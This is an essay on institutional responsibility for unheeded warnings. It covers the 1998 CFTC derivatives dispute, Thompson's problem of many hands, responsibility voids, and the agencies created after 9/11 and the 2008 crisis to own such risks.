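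Suppose a driver tells the railway company's managers about the leaning signal post on the slipping hillside. If they tell the county, it may press them to close the line, so they send their own surveyor first to stay in control of what happens next. Meanwhile the geology office knows about the crack but can't connect it with the leaning post, because nobody has told the office about the post.

A geologist hears about the post anyway and asks for the company's inspection records. The company's lawyers reply that the county has no authority over railway property. The county and the company can then argue for months about whether the county may ask, without anyone examining the slope.

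Eventually the council leader calls a meeting. The railway company objects to closing the line, and the highways department objects to paying for drainage. Everyone can accept a leaflet telling walkers how to report a landslip, so they approve one.

That leaves the drainage, which is expensive, and whoever takes it on will be blamed if the slope collapses anyway. The geology office refers the matter by letter to the highways department, which refers it by letter to the railway company. Each letter describes the rules correctly and allows its sender to close the file.

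### Seventy-five questions about derivatives

American financial regulators had a dispute of this kind in 1998, ten years before the rescue of AIG. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date on terms fixed now. A much larger market had grown in privately negotiated derivatives. About half of that market was swaps, in which one party might pay a fixed interest rate and receive a variable one.

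In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, CFTC chair Brooksley Born (1998) cited an industry survey showing $28.7 trillion in the main types of these derivatives, measured by "notional" amount, the sum used to calculate payments. She put the contracts' market value at about $860 billion.

In October 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported 360 losses by users of derivatives. More than half involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. The GAO recommended a review of sales practices. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), who made up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, could have carried it out together. On 11 March 1998 the treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, told a House committee on the group's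 behalf that it would not. The group had no budget of its own, and each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role".

Eight weeks later the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a "concept release", which is a request for comments before an agency decides whether to propose rules. The CFTC asked 75 questions, including whether dealers should meet capital requirements or report their positions. It left its existing exemptions in place and said it had "no preconceived result in mind". One of its four commissioners, Barbara Holum, dissented because she thought some of the questions might not suit a private market.

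The same day, Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected. On 5 June they asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from making new rules on swaps and to have the Working Group study the market.

### Why a question could frighten the market

Their main argument was about legal certainty, meaning confidence that courts would enforce a contract. American law generally made a futures contract illegal unless the parties traded it on a regulated exchange, and nobody had settled whether a swap was a kind of future. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt swaps without deciding whether they were futures, and the agency exempted most of them the following year.

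The exemption had a gap. In 1982, Congress had written into law a truce between the SEC and the CFTC that banned most futures on individual securities, and the CFTC could not waive the ban. A swap based on shares could therefore be illegal if it counted as a future, as the GAO explained in *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). A bank that had lost money on such a swap might ask a court to cancel it. By asking whether it should regulate swaps more closely, the CFTC seemed to imply that they were futures.

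Summers argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the release had upset a ten-year understanding that the market could grow without an answer to this question. He warned that business would move abroad. Lindsey (1998) gave the SEC's view in *Concerning Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments* that Congress never meant the CFTC to regulate trading outside exchanges.

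The objectors also doubted that the market needed more rules. In *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) pointed out that Congress had designed the law for grain, which a trader might corner because each harvest yields a limited and generally known supply. Nobody could corner the supply of dollars or government bonds. Most parties to swaps were professionals who checked one another's credit, and regulators already supervised many of the dealers. He expected derivatives losses to "mushroom" in the next downturn, but saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability.

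Born answered that the market had changed since 1993. Swaps were becoming more standardised, less experienced users had arrived, and firms wanted central clearing houses, which would stand between buyers and sellers and concentrate their risks. Her staff had looked for signs that the release had disrupted trading and found none. She warned that if Congress restricted the CFTC, no other federal regulator could respond to an emergency in the parts of the market where only the CFTC had authority.

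The evidence of disruption was thin. Summers relied largely on reports from market participants, such as a software company that had chosen to do its derivatives business in Britain. But the legal worry was real. At a discussion with the GAO and others in February 1999, one participant said clients had inundated his firm with calls about whether their contracts were enforceable.

Congress could have protected existing contracts and still let the CFTC develop proposals. The objectors wanted to stop the CFTC from acting, and some doubted its right even to ask questions. Summers told senators there was no consensus that the CFTC had legal authority to "raise questions about possible regulation of this market". The attitude had changed markedly since March, when Rubin left each agency to decide its own role, although his letter dealt only with sales practices and the CFTC's questions were much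 broader.

### From the freeze to the 2000 Act

In late July Born promised not to propose new swap rules until Congress reconvened the next year. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had traded heavily in derivatives, nearly failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's creditors together to arrange a private rescue. According to the GAO, the CFTC thought the episode showed why its questions needed answers. That autumn Congress nevertheless ordered the CFTC not to propose or issue new rules on swaps before the end of March 1999, though the agency could still read the comments it had received.

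Leaders of the agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, had meanwhile asked the Working Group for a study. By the time the group finished it, William Rainer had replaced Born. In an October 1999 memo to a colleague, John Williams, an economist on the White House staff, wrote that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences. He added that the question of who would regulate the market if the need arose "is left open" (Williams 1999, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*).

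In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended removing most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforces. As safeguards, clearing houses would need a regulator, and the exemption would not cover commodities with limited supplies. The group's four agencies also wanted more information about affiliates of securities and futures firms, although Greenspan declined to endorse that part.

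They recommended no action on the few dealers affiliated with other businesses, such as insurance companies, because these had a small share of the market and their trading partners seemed able to discipline them. AIG Financial Products belonged to an insurance group. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which later supervised AIG, reviewed the report and supported its conclusions.

President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000, according to Mitchell's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Congress had passed it inside a much larger bill. Jickling (2003) wrote in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* that the Act "codified the unregulated status of certain derivatives".

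### How much of the dispute was about turf?

Born thought the other agencies wanted the CFTC's jurisdiction. A House bill would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury's approval before acting on swaps, and would have set up a new group to review the rules. Six of the group's eight seats would have gone to agencies that, by her account, had already told Congress to divide the CFTC's powers over swaps among themselves. The bill would have stopped the CFTC from acting but left the other agencies free to pursue their own plans.

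The CFTC also defended its own jurisdiction. In December 1997 the SEC proposed lighter rules for some derivatives dealers. In February 1998, more than two months before the concept release, the CFTC objected that the plan might conflict with its exclusive authority. That exchange probably caused some of the other agencies' suspicion in May.

Competition for authority explains why so much of the argument in 1998 was about who could ask about the risks of swaps better than it explains why the agencies that won did not regulate swaps themselves. If the Federal Reserve had thought swaps were dangerous, it could have asked Congress for power over them. Instead, Greenspan wanted lighter rules even for financial futures traded on exchanges. He believed that private firms policed one another well, and that belief probably affected the outcome more than any wish to take the CFTC's powers.

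The CFTC's questions about capital and reporting touched on two of the weaknesses that later brought down AIG. Nobody can know whether the agency would have turned those questions into rules, whether the rules would have covered AIG Financial Products, or whether they would still have been in force in 2008.

### The uses of rivalry and secrecy

Rivals sometimes have good reason to search for mistakes that colleagues would overlook. The SEC and the Treasury identified a real legal problem with the CFTC's approach, and the CFTC had already found a possible conflict in the SEC's plan. Downs argued that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, often making it too optimistic. Leaders need extra channels of information to check what they hear, even if those channels may look wasteful.

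A rival agency can also take a rejected warning to a new audience. If one department had been responsible for all financial regulation, its head could have turned down Born's idea in private. Because she led an independent commission, she could publish her questions and defend them before Congress. Going to Congress did little to help her case, because lawmakers also heard the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC argue against her. But it left a public record of the warning and the reasons for rejecting it.

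Secrecy can also be justified. An intelligence agency may lose a source if too many people see a report, and a trading firm can lose money if competitors learn its positions. It is hard to protect such information without hiding a danger from the people who could deal with it.

The CFTC faced this difficulty with Long-Term Capital Management. Its staff received the fund's annual accounts in March 1998, saw no cause for concern and did not share them with other regulators. According to the GAO, the CFTC could legally share information with another federal agency only if that agency asked. Other regulators were unlikely to ask for a warning they did not know existed. The CFTC replied that it could have invited a request if it had been worried. That is a sensible way round the rule, but it only works if the agency holding the accounts recognises the danger on its own.

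### What makes agencies share

In *Getting Agencies to Work Together* (1998), Eugene Bardach, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, studied American agencies that had tried to collaborate. He described collaboration as a capacity that managers must build. They need staff and money for the joint work, people who can make commitments for their agencies, and a way to settle disputes. Trust helps, but it usually grows out of working together. He mostly judged how well agencies had learned to cooperate, because the benefits to the public were hard to measure.

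Later studies found that agencies also need a reason to cooperate. In 2008 Chris Ansell and Alison Gash reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies made decisions jointly with outside groups. Participants had less reason to cooperate if they could get what they wanted elsewhere, as the Treasury and its allies could by going to Congress in 1998. Small early successes helped build trust. In a 2007 study of Swedish employment programmes, Martin Lundin found that trust and compatible goals mattered in combination, so trust alone may do little for agencies that want different things.

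This research deals mainly with ongoing joint work, such as running a service or managing a river, where people meet often and can repay favours. A warning about a rare disaster may pass between officials who have never met. Many of the studies also start with agencies that had already agreed to talk, so they are less useful for understanding agencies that never did.

The CFTC made one useful deal even during the derivatives dispute. The London Clearing House wanted American firms to be able to use its new clearing service for swaps. According to the GAO, the CFTC agreed in March 1999 to an exemption allowing this, but the exemption would not take effect until the CFTC and Britain's Financial Services Authority had extended their agreement to share information. The British regulator would supervise the clearing house, and the CFTC would have an established way to request information about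 it.

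## Who is answerable when many people let a warning pass?

The owner of a risk has to answer for what happens. When a warning had no owner, an inquiry must decide afterwards whether anyone should answer for the harm, and the people involved often blame one another, as the contractors on Grenfell Tower did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He examined the excuses officials give and argued that individual officials were responsible more often than the usual theories allowed.

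### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Blaming whoever is in charge is the simplest approach, but leaders have limited control over their subordinates and may have had no chance to prevent a particular mistake. Many are also quite willing to "take responsibility", which Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls a familiar ritual. The leader typically suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops.

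Blaming the whole organisation has a different fault, because it treats an official who protested the same as one who pushed the policy through. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's later book, lists the distinctions Thompson wanted to keep: people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than its supporters, and people with more knowledge or resources are more responsible than those with less.

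Thompson therefore defended personal responsibility. In his view, officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. His test of causation is deliberately weak. A person meets it if the outcome would not have happened without their contribution, so many people can meet it, and doing so does not make anyone responsible for the whole disaster.

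People keep this kind of responsibility when they change jobs. Abe Beame was mayor of New York when the city nearly ran out of money in the 1970s. Thompson put little blame on him for the emergency measures he took as mayor, but did blame him for the accounting practices that had led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and controller.

### Three officials and a widening crack

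Suppose the walker on the hillside tells the geology office that the crack above the railway has doubled in width since yesterday. The clerk emails two managers at the railway company but writes only that someone has reported a crack. The company closes a line only if both managers agree. The operations manager reads the email and decides to wait for next month's inspection. The safety manager never opens it. Four days later the slope collapses onto a train.

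The operations manager can say that the line would have stayed open whatever she did, because the safety manager had not read the warning, and he can say the same about her. Both statements are true, so on the simple test neither manager caused the line to stay open. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it clears one person, it clears everyone, and nobody is answerable. Thompson avoids this result by using a refinement from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other sufficient cause. If the safety manager had done his job, the operations manager's decision to wait would have kept the line open by itself, so her decision counts as a cause, and his failure to read the warning counts for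 the same reason.

The excuse is stronger when the official can add that a replacement would have done more harm. Wikisum's *Thompson*, unsigned notes by graduate students on the 1980 paper, gives the example of Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep someone worse from taking it.

The clerk can say that closing railways is not her job. According to the notes, Thompson accepts this excuse when the person's position really is remote from the events. It covers the decision to keep the line open, which she had no authority over, but it doesn't cover her failure to tell the managers that the crack was growing, because only she could have told them. New York's insurance officials had the same excuse for AIG's swaps, but it was weaker because their department had helped leave the swaps unregulated.

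The safety manager says he did not know about the crack. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials need not foresee the exact mistake, but they should expect common kinds of mistake and take reasonable precautions. If the manager often left warnings unread, he was negligent. If he was in hospital, the question is why nobody was covering for him. Ignorance is a better excuse for the operations manager, because nothing in the email suggested that the crack was widening, but she could have called to ask.

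The operations manager might also say that she had no choice, since closing a busy line would have stranded thousands of passengers. Thompson compares such officials to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and we can judge it once we know his realistic alternatives. The operations manager could have slowed the trains or sent a surveyor.

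It is hard to say which of the three caused the crash. It is much easier to say who left out the detail, who put off the inspection and who did not read the email, and Thompson recommends describing outcomes this specifically. But he concedes that even after an inquiry has given everyone their share of blame, the total can seem far too small for the harm. In this case people died, and one of the failures was as ordinary as not opening an email.

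### Voids and fragmented responsibility

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two things that can happen when many people contribute to an outcome. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features.

Their example of fragmentation is a committee choosing an economist. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair's vote breaks in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie and could have made the choice of a theorist less likely by voting for Charlie, so that member is responsible for the appointment of a theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for the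 appointment of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

Responsibility for the train crash is fragmented too. The clerk is responsible for the managers not learning that the crack was growing, and the managers are responsible for the line staying open.

A void is possible even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failure, because picking the other place would have been just as likely to fail. Braham and van Hees also describe voids in which everyone acts on a false belief that they had good reason to hold. The Houston laboratory may have come close to this kind of void, since its staff did not know that the patients' own doctors had missed the alerts.

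Ideally, a procedure would never produce a void or fragment responsibility. Braham and van Hees prove that only a dictatorship can guarantee this. A dictator here is someone who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes, and that people are responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and could have made their contribution less likely.

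The theorem shows only that one of the two problems can arise under any other procedure. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with an abstract game, adapted here to a railway. Any one of three managers can close the line. If nobody does, any one of them can order the trains to slow down, and trains run normally only if all three choose that. Suppose each is certain that the others will choose normal running, and all three choose it. Each could have closed the line or slowed the trains, so all three are fully and equally responsible. If one of them closes the line instead, that manager is responsible for every feature of the outcome, while the others are responsible only for the trains not running slowly.

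Nobody has sole control over a risk that crosses agencies or countries, so we can't rule out both voids and fragmentation in responsibility for it. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, because a void lets people who caused serious harm escape blame. But fragmentation lets people argue about their shares. Someone would have to decide whether leaving out the detail was worse than not reading the email, and each official has an interest in the answer.

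### A panel that overrules all its members

Suppose that after the crash the company appoints three specialists to decide whether trains may run again. The line counts as safe only if the drain is clear, the slope is still and the alarm works. The specialists vote on each condition separately.

| Panel member | Is the drain clear? | Is the slope still? | Does the alarm work? | Is the line safe? |
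|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geologist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Signalling engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so under the rule the trains run, even though every panel member thinks the line is unsafe. Each specialist is also outvoted on the subject they know best.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit argues that in such a case we can't hold the members responsible for the conclusion, because all of them opposed it. If another train crashes, no one can be held responsible for that conclusion unless the panel itself can be. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues more generally that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are "conversable" agents, and all such agents are. By a conversable agent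 he means roughly one that can answer for its views and correct them when others point out a mistake. He also argues on practical grounds that if groups could never be responsible, people could organise themselves so that the group did harm and no one had to answer for it. Blaming the group gives its members a reason to repair its procedures.

Braham and van Hees reply that the gap in the panel's case need not exist. The drainage engineer could have voted that the slope was moving, which would have closed the line. She did not believe it was, but they think such strategic voting can be a reasonable option, and that someone who had this option can be responsible for not taking it. This argument is less convincing for a safety panel, which depends on specialists reporting what they really think. But she could also have told the others, honestly, that she thought the line was unsafe and asked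 whether they agreed.

Others reject group responsibility. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that blaming corporations achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The conflict is clearest when members suffer for something they did not do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg recognised that holding a whole group liable for the faults of a few runs against liberal ideals of individual responsibility. Pettit answers that members are responsible for their own part in what the group did, which may be nothing, and that they also share in the group's responsibility, because membership gives them at least some influence over the group.

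Thompson is willing to fine or condemn organisations, whether or not they are moral agents. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because individuals still bear much of the burden and have to put things right.

### Responsibility for what comes next

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors define the problem of many hands more narrowly than Thompson does. According to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can. The panel fits this definition if Pettit is right, but the clerk and the two managers do not clearly fit it, because each bears some of the responsibility.

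*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* explains that Van de Poel and Zwart also distinguish a backward-looking version of the problem from a forward-looking one. In the first, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a task needs several people to act together, and someone must decide who will do what. Different people can be responsible in each case. A safety manager hired after a crash is not to blame for it, but can still have a duty to make sure that somebody reads the next warning. Van de Poel and Sand ask how much control each kind of responsibility requires, given that some risks cannot be known until they occur.

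In later work, Thompson proposes that an inquiry separate individual errors from structural defects. On the railway, the unread email was an individual error, while the rule that two managers had to agree was a structural defect, because nobody checked that both had seen the warning. Responsibility for a bad rule is often spread across many hands too, since some of the people who shaped it have left, some knew about the defect but could not change it, and others could have changed it but did not know. So Thompson would name particular people to oversee the structure from now on and to make or recommend changes. If warnings are missed again, those people would have to answer for it, even if many others contributed.

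At the British housing department, this approach would have directed attention to Brian Martin's superiors. They could be answerable for relying so heavily on him, even if they had not heard of any particular warning.

Overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and they need to know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. The best information about an organisation often comes from friends inside it, and an overseer who relies on them may be slow to criticise them.

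Thompson found both difficulties in the regulation of offshore drilling before April 2010, when an explosion on a rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. Several agencies oversaw drilling, and none had overall authority. The main agency had to promote the industry as well as keep it safe, and its experts moved in the same circles as the people they regulated. He wanted the government to separate the conflicting tasks, which it did, and to add an advisory council of citizens more willing to challenge the experts.

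Thompson's financial example concerns the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. In 2010 the US Senate voted for an independent board that would choose the agency for each new security. The board would also judge how well the ratings performed, but it would not check the ratings itself. Thompson liked this narrow role because an overseer who repeats everyone else's work soon needs oversight too.

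These cases show what design responsibility might look like, but they are weak evidence that it works. Thompson calls them illustrative sketches. Congress left the ratings board out of the final law and had earlier failed to pass a bill requiring citizens' councils in regions outside Alaska. Both proposals relied on a legislature with authority over everyone involved. For a risk that crosses national borders, governments would first have to agree to create the overseer and share their information with it.

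### Blame and candour

Thompson's approach requires inquiries to find out who did what. That may be harder if witnesses expect to suffer for telling the truth.

The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this choice weakened its work. The Commission reported that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so a reformer could not tell which posts to redesign. Richard Falkenrath, a former White House aide, said that refusing to name names sent the wrong message to future officials. But the Commission produced a unanimous report, while the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose majority made some effort to identify those responsible, split along party lines. Thompson replies that an inquiry can establish who made a decision, and what else they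 could have done, without punishing them. Witnesses may doubt that they will go unpunished, especially if prosecutors or employers can read the findings.

The problem is more serious before a disaster, while someone could still correct the mistake. Suppose the clerk realises the next morning that she forgot to mention the widening crack. If she admits it, she will be reprimanded, a harm to her of r. If she keeps quiet, there is a probability p that the slope will collapse and an inquiry will trace the omission to her, in which case she will lose her job, a harm of J. If she thinks only of herself, she will admit the mistake when r is less than p × J. If p is one in twenty, losing her job must be more than twenty times as bad as the reprimand for her to admit it.

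Threatening her with a worse punishment after a disaster is therefore a poor way to get her to speak up, because she will probably never face it. Removing the reprimand works better, and so does keeping records that make silence easier to detect. Legal protection for people who report incidents, on a railway or at an AI company, also lowers r. But a clerk who can admit any mistake without being punished has less reason to be careful. An employer can limit this problem by forgiving mistakes that people report promptly and punishing those they hide.

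Fear of blame can also produce too many warnings. If the managers could lose their jobs for missing one, they might forward every report to everyone they know, making the urgent reports harder to find. An overseer who must answer for lost warnings is instead tempted to record as few as possible. Thompson's case studies do not measure how strong these effects are, so we cannot use them to determine how much blame is too much.

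## What happened when governments named an owner?

Thompson advises making particular people responsible for a danger from now on. Governments often do something similar after a disaster. Since 2004 the United States, Britain and the European Union have created bodies to deal with terrorism, financial crises, unsafe buildings and pandemics. Most of these bodies have faced a serious test.

### Terrorism after 2004

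The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was in charge of the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi. In December 2004 Congress responded by creating a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together what they knew about terrorism.

The head of the CIA had previously overseen the other agencies but had little control over their money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*, the CIA's head could move funds between agencies only if they did not object. The new Director could move funds after consulting the agencies and getting approval from the White House budget office, and could also withhold money from an agency that ignored the Director's priorities. But almost every agency still belonged to a department with its own cabinet secretary, and the Act required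 the president to issue guidelines protecting those departments' responsibilities. In 2007 the second Director, Michael McConnell, complained that he had no direct line authority over any agency except the CIA. The House Intelligence Committee was disappointed that he had not used his powers to take a more directive role.

The U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section makes the NCTC the government's primary organisation for analysing intelligence on terrorism, except for purely domestic terrorism. The NCTC can assign tasks to other agencies as part of its planning, but its head may not direct their operations. If an agency disputes an assignment, the Director of National Intelligence decides, and the agency can appeal that decision to the president. The law as written gave the 9/11 Commission much of what it had wanted.

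### A father at the embassy

On 18 November 2009 a Nigerian man told officers at the American embassy in Abuja that his son might have come under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen. On 25 December the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. The device caught fire instead of exploding, and injured him and two other passengers. The crew restrained him.

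The agencies also knew something of the plans of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and they had reports about a man who later turned out to be Abdulmutallab. Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all this material. In its summary of an internal review, the White House (2010) therefore concluded that poor information sharing had not caused the failure.

The father's warning reached several people who could have stopped his son from flying. The State Department misspelled the son's name when it checked for a visa, and at first concluded that he did not have a valid one. Embassy officials recommended putting him on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and in the NCTC's watchlisting office thought there was too little evidence, so his name went only into a general database of terrorist identities. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest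 Airlines Flight 253* (2010) explains that the watchlisting office processed whatever other agencies sent and did not normally look for more information. The State Department could have revoked the visa on its own authority, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to judge who was dangerous.

There were ordinary mistakes too. The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile had a wrong setting. This fault was much like the one at the Houston hospital.

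Both inquiries also found that nobody had taken charge. The White House review found that no part of the counterterrorism community had assumed responsibility for the reports about the plot and followed them through. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The NCTC defended this arrangement, telling the Committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for piecing together the intelligence or for failing to do so, and that tracking threats should be a team effort. The NCTC's daily threat reports followed only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest.

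Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that this was unlike 2001, because the agencies had shared their information. Two members of the Committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied that it was essentially the same problem. Blair had a point about access, since in 2000 the FBI agents who needed to know about Mihdhar's visa could not see the cables. But Chambliss and Burr were right about responsibility, because Congress had given the NCTC the primary role in analysing terrorism, and the NCTC had not made any of its staff responsible for following every threat to the end.

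This failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Intelligence officials told the Committee that the relevant reports were among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing. Analysts were concentrating on attacks they expected against Americans in Yemen. The White House thought no reorganisation was necessary because the same system had stopped many other plots, though outsiders can't check most of those cases. But the embassy made its recommendation before the attack, so at least some officials had recognised the danger without hindsight.

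After the bomb attack on the airliner, President Obama told the NCTC to set up a process for pursuing terrorist leads thoroughly. Congress had named the center as the owner five years earlier, but it had no such explicit instruction until then. The NCTC created a Pursuit Group for this work, and ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center*, an official history, lists the task as the latest addition to the center's responsibilities.

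### A shrinking office

In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40% by the end of September. Its director, Tulsi Gabbard, called the office bloated and inefficient. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put the reduction at about 35%, from slightly under 2,000 employees. By June 2026 about 1,300 remained, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026).

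Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, then became acting Director and made further cuts. By late July the office was little more than half its original size (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, 2026). Jay Clayton succeeded him that summer and also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

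The cuts largely spared the NCTC, the biggest part of the office, but fell heavily on the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the agencies and had lost about 20 people by June. The NCTC's director, Joe Kent, resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran (Kim, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, 2026). Senators scheduled a hearing on a permanent successor for 18 November (Legis1, *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing*, 2026).

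Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the office had grown far beyond its original mandate. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, were open to responsible reductions but warned that large new cuts could jeopardise an organisation created to prevent another 11 September (CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* quotes both sides). A small office may be as good as a large one at deciding who should follow up a lead, but it will struggle to follow up leads itself. The Senate's 2010 report listed inadequate staffing at the NCTC among the reasons nobody connected the reports on Abdulmutallab.

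### Three watchers of the financial system

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted somebody to watch the whole financial system as well as individual firms. The United States, the European Union and Britain each gave the job to a committee, but the committees have very different powers.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members run financial agencies. It can place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could endanger the financial system. It can also recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

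The Council put AIG under the Federal Reserve's supervision in 2013 and released it in 2017. Another insurer, MetLife, persuaded a federal court to overturn its designation in 2016, and the last company left the list in 2018. The power to designate companies may still have been useful. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had sold most of its business before its release, and designation may have given it a reason to become less dangerous.

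Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, received its permanent powers in 2013. It can order the two main financial regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgage lending. It also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones.

The buffer addresses the problem of the ten prudent banks that all sold the same bonds. Suppose the Committee raises their capital requirement from 10% to 12% of assets in good times, so each bank holds £12 million of capital against £100 million of assets. The bonds then lose 4% of their value, which costs each bank £2 million and leaves it with £10 million of capital and £98 million of assets, a ratio of 10.2%. If the Committee then lowers the requirement to 10%, no bank has to sell anything, and the spiral does not start. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread,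 the Committee cut the real buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which began work in 2011, can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. Governments and regulators must act on its recommendations or explain why they have not, a rule known as "act or explain", but they don't have to reply to its warnings. In 2016 the Board warned eight countries about their housing markets. It took the Board until 2019 to press harder by sending recommendations to six of them, where it thought the dangers remained.

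### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the government promised to protect all its depositors to keep the panic from spreading.

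Unlike AIG's swaps, Silicon Valley Bank's risks had an owner. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank, knew of its weaknesses and could order it to fix them. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and had been too slow to make the bank fix those they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed looser rules for banks of its size and a less demanding approach to supervision.

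The Council's responsibility is harder to judge. On 6 March the chairman of the federal deposit insurer, who was a Council member, said publicly that American banks had about $620 billion of losses on securities they had not yet sold. The Council could have recommended tougher standards, but the recommendation would have gone to agencies whose heads sit on the Council. It had never completed a formal recommendation of this kind, though it proposed one on money market funds in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission then changed its own rules, so the threat of a recommendation may have been enough.

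The Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, using powers over failing banks that Parliament had given it after the run on Northern Rock. This time the authorities knew who could give the order, although the sale was also easier because the subsidiary was small and had a willing buyer.

The Financial Policy Committee faced a harder test in September 2022, when falling prices for British government bonds forced pension funds that had borrowed against them to sell more of them. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The Committee had examined this danger in 2018, but it could not give orders to the pensions regulator, and many of the funds involved were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. In March 2023 the Committee recommended that the regulator set minimum standards of resilience, and the regulator did so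 the next month.

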